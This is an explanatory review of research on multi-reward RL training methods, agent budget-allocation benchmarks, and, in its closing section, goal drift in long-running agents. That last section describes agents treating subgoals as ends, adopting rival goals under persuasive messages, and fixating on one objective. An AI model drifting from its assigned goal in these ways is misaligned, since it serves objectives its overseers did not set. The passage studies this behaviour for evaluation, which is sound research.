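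Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or GDPO, has three steps. For each attempt, it first applies the GRPO formula to every reward *k* separately, which gives an advantage Aₖ. It then adds these advantages, with a weight wₖ for each reward:

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

Finally, it normalises these sums over every attempt in the batch, which stops the updates from growing as designers add rewards. With equal weights, the first two steps are the same as MO-GRPO.

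| Rewards of the two attempts | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The batch step divides all of these values by the same number, so winning on both rewards still counts twice as much as winning on one.

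GDPO can still give zero advantage to attempts with different strengths, as in the last row. Suppose three attempts each earn exactly one of two rewards, such as (1, 1, 0) on the first and (0, 0, 1) on the second. The second reward is always one minus the first, so with equal weights the two normalised rewards add up to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights it doesn't.

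### How much GDPO improves training

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Training | 1.5 billion: accuracy | 1.5 billion: correct format | 3 billion: accuracy | 3 billion: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
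| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that a group with totals of 0 and 2 gets larger advantages than one with totals of 0 and 1. The smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. This is probably because format mattered most in groups whose attempts tied on correctness. The division gives a format difference in such a group full weight, but without it, a difference of 1 has to compete with correctness differences of up to 6 in other groups.

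For mathematics, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The gains were largest on AIME, a difficult competition for school students. Each cell shows accuracy, with the share of answers over the token limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
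| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons and less accurate in four. The often-quoted gain of up to 6.3 points is GDPO's improvement over GRPO in the smallest model. All three models were still less accurate on AIME after GDPO than before training, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit but didn't eliminate the loss.

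The easy reward still won at first with either method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on two rewards passed more tests with GDPO than with GRPO, for example 48.4% against 45.1% on the TACO benchmark. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO model's programs had fewer errors and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

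Separate normalisation has also helped outside text problems. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) used rewards for precision, coverage and language quality to train a model to describe images. When they normalised only the sum of the rewards, the model scored below its starting point on all three captioning benchmarks. On one of them, its score fell from 43.3 to 38.0, whereas it rose to 52.0 when they normalised the rewards separately. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that an image generator trained with GDPO improved on both of its rewards, while training on either one alone made the other worse.

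### Why a smaller weight may change nothing

A designer who cares more about correctness than length might give the length reward a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many AIME answers exceeded the length limit. The number rose clearly only when they reduced the weight to 0.25.

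The AIME results for that model suggest why. GDPO training with equal weights cut the share of overlong answers by 85.4 percentage points and accuracy by 2.3 points, so the average reward per answer rose by 0.854 for length and fell by 0.023 for correctness. With the length reward weighted at 0.25, the gain would still be about 0.21, roughly nine times the loss. The weight would have to fall below about 0.03 for the loss to exceed the gain. An easy reward is one the model can raise a lot while giving up little of the others, so moderate changes to its weight don't alter which policy scores best.

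GRPO can also cancel the weight. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and normalisation removes a weight of 0.25 as it would any other scaling factor. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 72% of groups, and each of these groups can train it to write shorter wrong answers with an update of ordinary strength.

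*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested this cancellation in language-model agents that received a small extra reward for their predictions at each step. Varying that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range barely changed the size of the advantages, and training collapsed at every setting. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a similar case, where attempts earn 1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 for disagreeing, and those that agree also get a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05. This extra term is too small to make a dissenting attempt score higher than one that agrees. But if all the attempts agree, only the extra term varies, and normalisation scales it up to full-sized advantages even when the shared answer is wrong.

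GDPO applies the weight after normalising each reward, so the weight doesn't cancel within a group. When every answer in a group is wrong, though, the model can still learn only about length.

### Paying for the easy quality only after the hard one

A *conditioned reward* pays for the easy quality only if the hard one reaches a threshold *t*:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = r_{\text{easy}} \times \mathbf{1}[\,r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\,]$$

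The last factor is 1 when the hard reward reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, so in mathematics only correct answers can earn the length reward.

| Answer | Ordinary total | Total with conditioned length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

When the rewards are added together as usual, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. If only correct answers can earn the reward for brevity, a group with no correct answers no longer pushes the model towards shorter answers.

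Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on DeepSeek-R1-7B, which had scored 55.4% on AIME before training.

| Method | AIME accuracy, ordinary length reward | AIME accuracy, conditioned | Over the limit, ordinary | Over the limit, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditioned reward, the model became more accurate than before training and still kept most of its answers within the limit. Conditioning helped GRPO less, raising accuracy on AIME but lowering it on three of the other four benchmarks. Smaller weights also worked as intended once the length reward was conditioned, with the share of overlong answers rising steadily as the weight fell.

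The drawback is that the easy quality gets no reward when the hard one is out of reach. In the example with a 2% success rate, every attempt would get a reward of zero in 72% of groups, so the model would get zero gradient from those prompts and couldn't learn about length from them either. This can block learning altogether if the hard quality depends on the easy one. For example, if software can't read an answer in the wrong format, the answer can't earn the correctness reward. If the format reward also requires correctness, the model gets no reward for learning the format first. Where the hard reward gives partial credit, a lower threshold would reduce this problem.

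In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that can write many tokens at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed. They found that the speed reward dominated training when every attempt at a prompt was wrong, so they discarded a prompt unless at least one attempt was correct and the attempts differed enough in speed. As with conditioning, the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

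Conditioning can also work where GDPO fails. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors, describes four failed attempts to train a search agent with GDPO. Giving the secondary rewards only for correct answers worked. These were one engineer's runs on small models, so they show that GDPO can fail in practice but not how often.

### What separate normalisation gets wrong

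Designers sometimes choose different scales on purpose. A designer who lets correctness range from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1 may want correctness to matter more, and normalising each reward separately removes that emphasis unless the designer restores it through the weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't suit objectives that differ in priority, such as safety and style.

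Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also stop the model from improving. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen with a quality reward that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised quality from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left them at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome, but a designer willing to accept somewhat longer answers if they were better would prefer GRPO's.

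GDPO can also keep an easy reward influential after the model has nearly mastered it. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and all but one of the correct answers follow the required format, as do all four wrong answers. With the ordinary sum, the misformatted correct answer and the wrong answers each total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage of −0.72. GDPO discourages the correct answer more strongly than the wrong ones, assigning them −1.54 and −0.58 respectively before the batch step, because the single format failure is so unusual in its group.

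Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where *s* is the fraction of the possible reward that the model already earns and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as *s* rises. If γ is 1 and the averages for the whole batch match this group's, correctness keeps half its weight and format keeps an eighth. The correct answer's advantage then becomes +0.16, and that of the wrong answers becomes −0.42. But a noisy or badly designed reward might never approach its maximum, and would then keep a high weight indefinitely even if the model couldn't earn any more of it.

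Noise is also a concern when a reward barely varies. If a judge's scores for eight equally good answers differ by a hundredth of a point, normalisation turns those differences into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a GRPO update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its reward, so a tenfold drop in the standard deviation raises that minimum a hundredfold. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, often a millionth. A constant that small helps when the reward is exactly constant but makes no practical difference when the standard deviation is a hundredth, although *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) suggests that it handles nearly constant rewards.

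Overlapping rewards create another imbalance. If two of three rewards measure the same thing and the third is independent, MO-GRPO's formula gives each duplicate a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third reward a correlation of 0.45. The duplicated quality counts twice as much even though every reward has the same scale. *CorrGRPO* (2026) corrects for correlations between rewards, but when added to GDPO's last step it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so the imbalance remains. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes GDPO more broadly for still combining the rewards before updating the model, because updates for conflicting preferences can then interfere with each other.

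The most damaging result for GDPO comes from *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Alibaba's cloud division, trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length.

| Method | 4 billion: accuracy | 4 billion: within limit | 8 billion: accuracy | 8 billion: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO on the sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
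| Separate normalisation, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

GDPO made the models much worse at mathematics than they had been before training, and almost perfect at the easy task of keeping answers short. Separate normalisation can't be the whole cause, since GDPO without the batch step did about as well as the ordinary sum. This points to the batch step, although Liu and colleagues found that some of their runs failed to converge without it. Performance didn't collapse in this way on tool calling, where Jiang and colleagues found GDPO slightly more accurate than the sum for both models they tested.

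DVAO, their own method, weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation. This cancels the normalisation, which divided by the same number, and restores the original differences. DVAO therefore ranks the attempts at a prompt exactly as the ordinary sum does, and changes only how much each prompt counts. Its good results suggest that, on these problems, the variance of the rewards within a group was not what limited the ordinary sum's performance.

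Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking with a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that gave long answers before they trained it. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and two or three training runs per method, accuracy was 33.2% for the ordinary sum, 40.0% for DVAO, 42.6% for GDPO and 49.9% for SA-MRPO. Before this training, the model scored 47.8%, with answers more than twice as long as after training with SA-MRPO. Another adaptive method, SAW, reached 47.4%, but the difference between SAW and SA-MRPO is about as large as the variation between runs.

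The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues' models already kept more than 90% of their answers within the limit, so the length reward left little room for improvement, and rare violations could have an outsized effect under GDPO. Wang and colleagues' model still had to learn to write shorter answers. A direct test would be to train one model with each method from several starting points that differ only in how often the model already meets the length limit.

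## How well do language-model agents divide a shared budget?

Most benchmarks can't measure how well an agent divides its effort during a run, because they give each problem a separate budget. In *R³-Bench*, the source of the example with ten actions, Wang and colleagues gave six problems a single shared budget.

### Six problems, one budget

Wang and colleagues took 300 problems each from olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. They divided each set into 50 contests, each with three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one in random order. A problem counted as hard if three reference models wrote long answers to it when working without a limit. The models in the contests didn't see the difficulty labels.

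The main results cover six models in two settings. Without tools, a model wrote one text with answers to all six problems, and the budget limited its tokens. With tools, it worked as an agent and the budget limited its actions. Only actions that compute something, such as compiling or running a program, counted toward the budget, so the agent could think, write files and submit answers without using it up.

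Each model's budget was 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. This puts similar pressure on models that write a lot and models that write little, but the budgets differ greatly in size. For six mathematics problems without tools, the 20% budget was 19,161 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 229 for GPT-5.5, which ran without its reasoning mode.

Wang and colleagues also tested a model on each problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. The success rates form a *response curve* for that problem. With curves for all six problems, dividing the budget becomes a *knapsack problem*, like choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. Each problem takes up part of the budget and offers some chance of a point. Comparing marginal values isn't enough, because a partial solution earns nothing.

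The agent can attempt each problem at any of the five effort levels or skip it. Six options for each of six problems make 46,656 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. The *oracle* is the combination with the highest expected score that fits the budget. Finding it requires knowing how often the agent solves each problem at each effort level, which the agent doesn't know.

Across six models, two settings, two budgets and three fields, the oracle scored higher than the model's own allocation in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

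| Model and task (with tools) | Budget | Problems solved | Oracle | Share of oracle score missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, code | 20% | 2.60 | 4.90 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, code | 20% | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics | 20% | 4.46 | 4.46 | 0% |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 80% | 0.80 | 4.32 | 81% |

The tie is weak evidence about skill at allocation. Claude Opus 4.8 had a budget of one action for the whole contest, so it had almost nothing to divide, and it must have solved most of the problems by reasoning alone. A model can also have a small gap and a low score. GPT-5.5 had two actions and solved fewer than two of the six programming problems, but no other use of those actions was expected to do noticeably better.

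A larger budget didn't always help. Tencent's Hy-3 model solved fewer problems with the 80% budget than with the 20% budget in both mathematics and abstract reasoning.

Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 problems per contest, or about 19 percentage points. Seeing all six problems at once explains little of this gap. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, with a generous budget, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points.

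### Where the missed points went

In the run with ten actions, the agent, DeepSeek-Chat, started with the third problem and used its whole budget there without solving it. It spent five actions writing and rewriting a program, then three more repairing a damaged file and fixing compilation errors. The ninth action produced a program that compiled, and the tenth ran a sample test, but the program was still wrong. Each action was a sensible response to the latest error, but the agent never checked whether its remaining actions would be better used on another problem.

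The third problem belonged to the easy group, and the same model had once solved it in three actions when given it alone. The oracle would have skipped it in favour of the four that needed less of the budget.

Wang and colleagues had ten people read 18,000 runs and choose one main cause for each problem that the oracle would have funded but the model missed. Under the tight budget, four of the six models missed problems most often because they had spent the budget on other problems. This accounted for 42% of the misses by GLM-5.2, 59% by Claude Opus 4.8, 66% by GPT-5.5 and 95% by Hy-3. Qwen3.7-Max most often reached the problem too late. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no dominant cause, though it often failed to put its answer into a final, valid form.

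With the looser budget, the usual mistake was to stop after partial progress. It accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses, 55% of GPT-5.5's and 38% of those by GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. So one problem crowded out the others mainly when the budget was tight, and agents with larger budgets tended to give up on problems they could have finished. Only one person read each run, so it's unclear how often a second reader would have chosen the same cause for a miss.

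The models also seem to have divided their tokens partly by the order of the problems, although that order was random. Under the tight budget without tools, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their tokens on the first of the six problems, when an equal share would be 16.7%. Under the looser budget, the range was 16.9% to 23.5%. At both budgets, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first.

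### What an oracle with hindsight can prove

A gap between the agent's score and the oracle's doesn't show that the agent chose badly. Suppose six problems look alike, but three need one action each and the other three are impossible. An agent with three actions can't do better than try three problems, and it will solve 1.5 of them on average. The oracle is given the three solvable problems and solves them all, so even a perfect agent would average half the oracle's score.

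The oracle in *R³-Bench* also benefits from luck, because its allocation is chosen and scored using the same runs. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time at every budget level. With five attempts at each of five levels, the success rates will differ by chance, and the highest will be 65% on average. If the budget allows any level, the oracle selects the one with the highest rate, and its score assumes a 65% chance of success on average, while the model in the contest still succeeds 40% of the time. This bias could produce many of the smaller gaps, but hardly Hy-3's 0.80 against 4.32. Choosing the allocation from some of the runs and scoring it on the others would remove the bias.

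Wang and colleagues also compare the models with an equal split, which can be chosen without an oracle. But their version counts a problem as solved if any of its 25 single runs succeeded using no more than a sixth of the budget. A problem that the model solves within that limit in one run out of ten would be counted as solved 93% of the time.

At the 80% budget without tools, the equal split beat some models' own allocations. Wang and colleagues report three of six models in their abstract but name four in their results: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their appendices define the measure but don't list the scores, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. Both numbers probably overstate how well the equal split did, because the paper counts its successes generously. An equal split could be useless at the 20% budget, where it left GPT-5.5 six tokens for each abstract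 reasoning problem.

### Looking at every problem first

A fairer test is to change how an agent allocates its effort without telling it anything it couldn't learn during the run. Wang and colleagues ran this test on three models with tools and the tight budget. Their first rule blocked a second action on any problem until the agent had acted on all six. A second version kept this rule and, after that first pass, also limited how often the agent could recheck an answer it hadn't changed.

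| Model and field | Actions | Own allocation | Try all first | Try all, limit rechecks | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, code | 7 | 2.60 | **4.10** | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | **4.72** | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 3 | **4.48** | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 2 | **1.22** | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

DeepSeek's improvement in code closed about two thirds of its gap to the oracle. Its new score of 4.10 with seven actions matched its earlier score with 28 actions and no rule. GLM-5.2 and Hy-3 also did better in code under both versions, but results in the other fields were mixed.

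In one programming contest, DeepSeek used three actions on each of the first two problems and one on the last, and solved two of the six. With the second version of the rule, it used two actions on the first problem and one on each of the others, and solved four.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule helps in programming because compiling and testing quickly reveal which problems deserve more work. Budget size may also explain the difference. In code, the three models had seven or eight actions, enough to try all six problems. In the other fields they had only two or three, so the rule could only forbid a second action on the same problem, and the agent never got the broad view that the rule was supposed to provide.

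The limit on rechecks should have had no effect in those fields because it applied only after the agent had tried every problem. But the scores for the two versions differed by up to 0.4, so differences of that size may come from chance or from the wording of the instructions. The first rule's gains in code are more convincing because they ranged from 0.56 to 1.50. Running the mathematics contests again with at least seven actions would show whether the field or the budget made the difference.

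### Planning without feedback

Trying every problem helps an agent because it learns something from each attempt. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested how well models allocate effort before they can learn from any attempts. A model sees about 30 problems from one field and a token budget, then writes a complete plan listing which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. In the main test, the budget is half the tokens the model had used to attempt all the problems.

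Al Nazi and Roy Dipta score the plan without carrying it out. They check it against a record of one earlier attempt at each problem, which shows whether the model succeeded and how many tokens it used. They tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 30 configurations. The problems came from benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge.

Each plan gets two scores. With *advisory* allocations, each problem uses up the amount recorded for it, regardless of how much the plan gave it, and scoring stops when the next problem no longer fits in the remaining budget. With *binding* allocations, a correct answer counts only if the plan gave the problem at least the recorded amount, and the whole allocation comes out of the budget whether or not the answer counts.

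The results are on a scale set by two references:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\text{plan}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Efficiency measures V, the number of problems solved, on a scale where attempting the problems in random order scores 0 and an oracle that knows the record scores 1. If a random order solves 10 problems and the oracle solves 18, a plan that solves 14 has an efficiency of 0.5.

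Average efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones, which correspond to 10.8 and 5.2 problems in the same example. With advisory allocations, the models chose and ordered problems only slightly better than chance. The binding score is harder to interpret because the random reference is calculated from each problem's recorded budget use, without any forecasting. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the model did worse than a random planner under the same rule.

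Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested how much of the drop came from poor forecasts by replacing the token allocations in each plan while keeping its problems and their order. They used 1,143 plans from a single round of planning, so the averages differ slightly from those above.

| Token allocations | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 |
| Equal split among the chosen problems, binding | −0.13 |
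| Recorded cost plus 20%, binding | 0.12 |
| The model's own, advisory | 0.21 |

Accurate forecasts with a small margin recovered 89% of the difference between binding and advisory scoring. The equal split, which requires no knowledge of the problems, recovered 57%. The original plans gave 80% of the chosen problems fewer tokens than their recorded usage, typically about a quarter of it. This agrees with the pilot in *BAGEN*, where models mostly underestimated how many tokens they would use.

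The instructions may have made the shortfall worse. Agents had to estimate the tokens needed to solve each problem, and under the binding rule that estimate became a limit. An agent whose estimates were too low as often as too high would fail on half of the problems. This effect can't explain allocations four times too small, but asking for a safe upper limit would be a fairer test.

A real limit might also lower performance less than the binding score implies, because a model can write a shorter solution when it knows it has fewer tokens. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked three models to solve the problems again within their own allocations, but the models stayed within the limit on only 6% to 37% of the problems. Accuracy rose slightly to moderately for all three, but that includes answers that ran over the limit.

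The models had some sense of which problems would use more of the budget. In sets containing only problems they had solved before, they put the problem that needed less budget ahead of the other in 61.5% of pairs, against 50% for a random order. Even in these sets, binding efficiency was negative for 66 of 71 plans, and misjudging which problems were solvable can't explain that.

Better forecasts may be possible using information already inside a model. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) trained small networks to predict a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a school mathematics problem after various numbers of tokens, based on the model's internal activity before it began to answer. Allocating a fixed budget using these forecasts raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points over an equal split and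 closed more than half of the gap to an oracle. The predictors had an advantage over the models in *TRIAGE* because they had learned from a hundred recorded attempts at each of more than 7,000 problems.

### A price for tokens

CLEAR, Wan and colleagues' method based on shadow prices, also leaves the allocation to a separate program, which has to find the price per token at which the problems together would use exactly the available budget.

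Suppose three problems share 450 tokens. They yield nothing until they have received 100, 200 and 350 tokens respectively. After that, the value of each rises to a peak of 1 over the next 100 tokens. (In the formula for φ(t), this means that β is 0.01 and α is about 0.0272.) For a given price λ, the best amount for a problem with threshold τ is

$$t^* = \tau + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[1 - W\!\left(\frac{\lambda e}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

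where W is the Lambert function, which reverses the calculation w·eʷ and comes with standard mathematical software. CLEAR starts with a trial price and adds up the amounts. If the total exceeds the budget, it raises the price, and if the total is too small, it lowers it. When tokens are free, the three problems would use 950. At a price of 0.0032 per token, the first two use exactly 450.

| Threshold | Equal split: tokens | Equal split: value | CLEAR: tokens | CLEAR: value | Cost of CLEAR's tokens |
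|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.82 | 175 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 150 | 0 | 275 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 350 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 450 | 0.82 | 450 | 1.93 | 1.44 |

At this price, the third problem would use 425 tokens, which would cost 1.36 but yield a value of only 0.96, so CLEAR gives it no tokens. The full 450 tokens would be enough to solve it, but they achieve about twice as much on the other two problems.

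When problems can drop out, there may be no price that balances the budget. Wan and colleagues say that exactly one price always does, but this is true only of the formula alone. In this example, the third problem drops out when the price reaches about 0.0023, and total use falls at once from about 890 tokens to 460, so no price makes the three problems use exactly 700. With a 700-token budget, the best plan is to solve the first two problems fully and leave 200 tokens unspent. In a batch of hundreds of problems, one such jump matters much less.

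Nobody knows the thresholds in advance, so CLEAR uses a small language model to predict the length of each answer from the question. It gives every problem the same α and β, so it drops problems it expects to need long answers, even those the main model could solve, and still spends budget on short problems that the main model always gets wrong.

Wan and colleagues tested it on a balanced mix of 500 mathematics problems. The columns show the average budget per problem.

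| Method | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.0% | 12.4% | 21.6% |
| In proportion to predicted length | 0.6% | 4.6% | 22.8% |
| Shortest predicted answers first | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| CLEAR | 14.6% | 16.4% | 22.8% |
| Oracle that knows true lengths | 19.0% | 21.6% | 26.0% |

At 256 tokens, CLEAR was nearly five times as accurate as an equal split, a larger gain than the threefold one in Wan and colleagues' summary. Most of the improvement came from abandoning long problems. Giving tokens only to the problems with the shortest predicted answers did almost as well, and at 512 tokens an even cruder rule that dropped the longer half of the problems scored 17.0%. Giving longer problems more tokens without dropping any was worse than an equal split, because almost every problem then got fewer tokens than it needed. With an ample budget, the choice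 of method hardly mattered.

### When tasks keep arriving

A contest presents all its problems at the start, but people often give an agent new work before it has finished earlier tasks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench to test how agents handle this. They used newer models than *R³-Bench* did, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Each model ran inside a coding agent on a computer with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The model could claim tasks as they arrived and start helper agents to work on several at once.

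A medium workload has ten tasks that arrive over 20 minutes, with a limit of 150 minutes for the whole set. A heavy workload has 20 tasks that arrive over an hour, with a limit of 240 minutes. For comparison, each agent also did the same tasks one by one in separate runs. The table gives the average score per task, with partial credit.

| Model | Medium: separate | Medium: shared | Heavy: separate | Heavy: shared |
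|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% |

Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 did almost equally well on the medium tasks in separate runs, but Kimi-K3 scored 14 points higher on the shared workload. The drops for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 on medium workloads were small enough to be due to chance. All five models lost at least 13 points on heavy workloads.

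The separate runs had no shared deadline, so part of each loss in the shared run is due to slowness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took an average of 321 minutes to do the tasks in a medium workload separately, more than twice the limit for the shared run. An agent that slow has to work on several tasks at once to finish in time. But Kimi-K3 was nearly as slow, at 295 minutes, and it lost 6.3 points, compared with 25.1 for DeepSeek.

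Most of the points the agents lost on the heavy workloads were for tasks they never claimed, hadn't finished at the limit, or completed only after using too much memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped claiming new tasks and worked on one at a time in every run, and GLM-5.3 did the same in some runs. As a result, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 48% of the heavy tasks unclaimed and GLM-5.3 left 25%, while Claude Opus 5 claimed them all.

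Zhu and colleagues then varied how GLM-5.3 took on work. In two of the four conditions, an outside program handed out a fixed number of tasks at a time.

| Way of taking on tasks | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, enforced | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Two at a time, enforced | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| The agent decides | 53.9% | 44.4% |
| The agent decides, with advice | 60.2% | 39.2% |

Working on one task at a time left 73% of the heavy tasks unclaimed. The task in progress held up all the others, even when much of its time was spent waiting for the model or a tool. Working on two at a time recovered most of the loss and required no judgement about the workload. The agent did not clearly do better than this rule when it managed the tasks itself.

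Claiming more tasks didn't always mean completing more. When GLM-5.3 received advice on resources and when to take on work, it claimed a larger share of the heavy tasks but scored lower. It exceeded the memory limit in 7 of 15 runs when all the tasks arrived at once, compared with 2 of 15 when they arrived gradually. Typical processor use was below 30% under every policy while tasks waited.

Using helper agents can take more tokens without solving more tasks. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, three coding agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens when they were allowed helpers. The share of tasks they solved changed by between −11.9 and +2.3 percentage points. The agent that misjudged its time limit had assigned 22 parts of a program to 20 helpers and waited for all of them to finish. It never combined or tested their work, and the program passed only 92 of 440 tests.

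AOS-Bench shows that the way an agent manages a workload can vary widely from run to run. Zhu and colleagues gave Kimi-K3 the same 30 tasks three times. It completed all 30 in the first and third runs, but six in the second, when it worked on one task at a time. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can pick the most valuable task, because every task counts equally and the agent must take them in order of arrival.

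## Do agents lose sight of the overall goal during long runs?

During a long run, an agent can gradually depart from the goal it was given, which researchers call *goal drift*. This differs from dividing a shared budget badly, which an agent may do while still working toward the right goal. The researchers' experiments cover three ways goal drift can happen.

An agent sometimes starts to treat a subgoal as its overall goal. For example, an agent that has to raise money for a project might keep raising money after it has enough. Safety researchers call this *intrinsification*. Sometimes an agent adopts a competing goal instead, perhaps because it keeps reading messages in favour of it. An agent that should balance several goals may also start to maximise one of them.

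New information can give an agent good reason to change its priorities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that no standard criterion separates this kind of adaptation from drift. Most of the experiments avoid this problem by stating the goal in writing and having the agent choose between actions that serve it and actions that don't.

### Earning profits before cutting emissions

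In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Every quarter, the agent gets new money and can buy or sell stocks. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any other message, gives it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock suits one goal or the other.

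In some runs, the agent received news stories about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, all favouring the rival goal. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. In other runs, the agent had instructions in its system prompt to maximise profits temporarily as a step toward cutting emissions. This phase lasted up to 64 quarters and left more than 95% of the portfolio in profitable stocks. The agent then had to notice that the fund had met its financial target, and had ten quarters to change course.

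Arike and colleagues scored drift in two ways, comparing each run with a baseline in which the same agent pursued its goal without interference. *Drift through actions* measures what the agent buys:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

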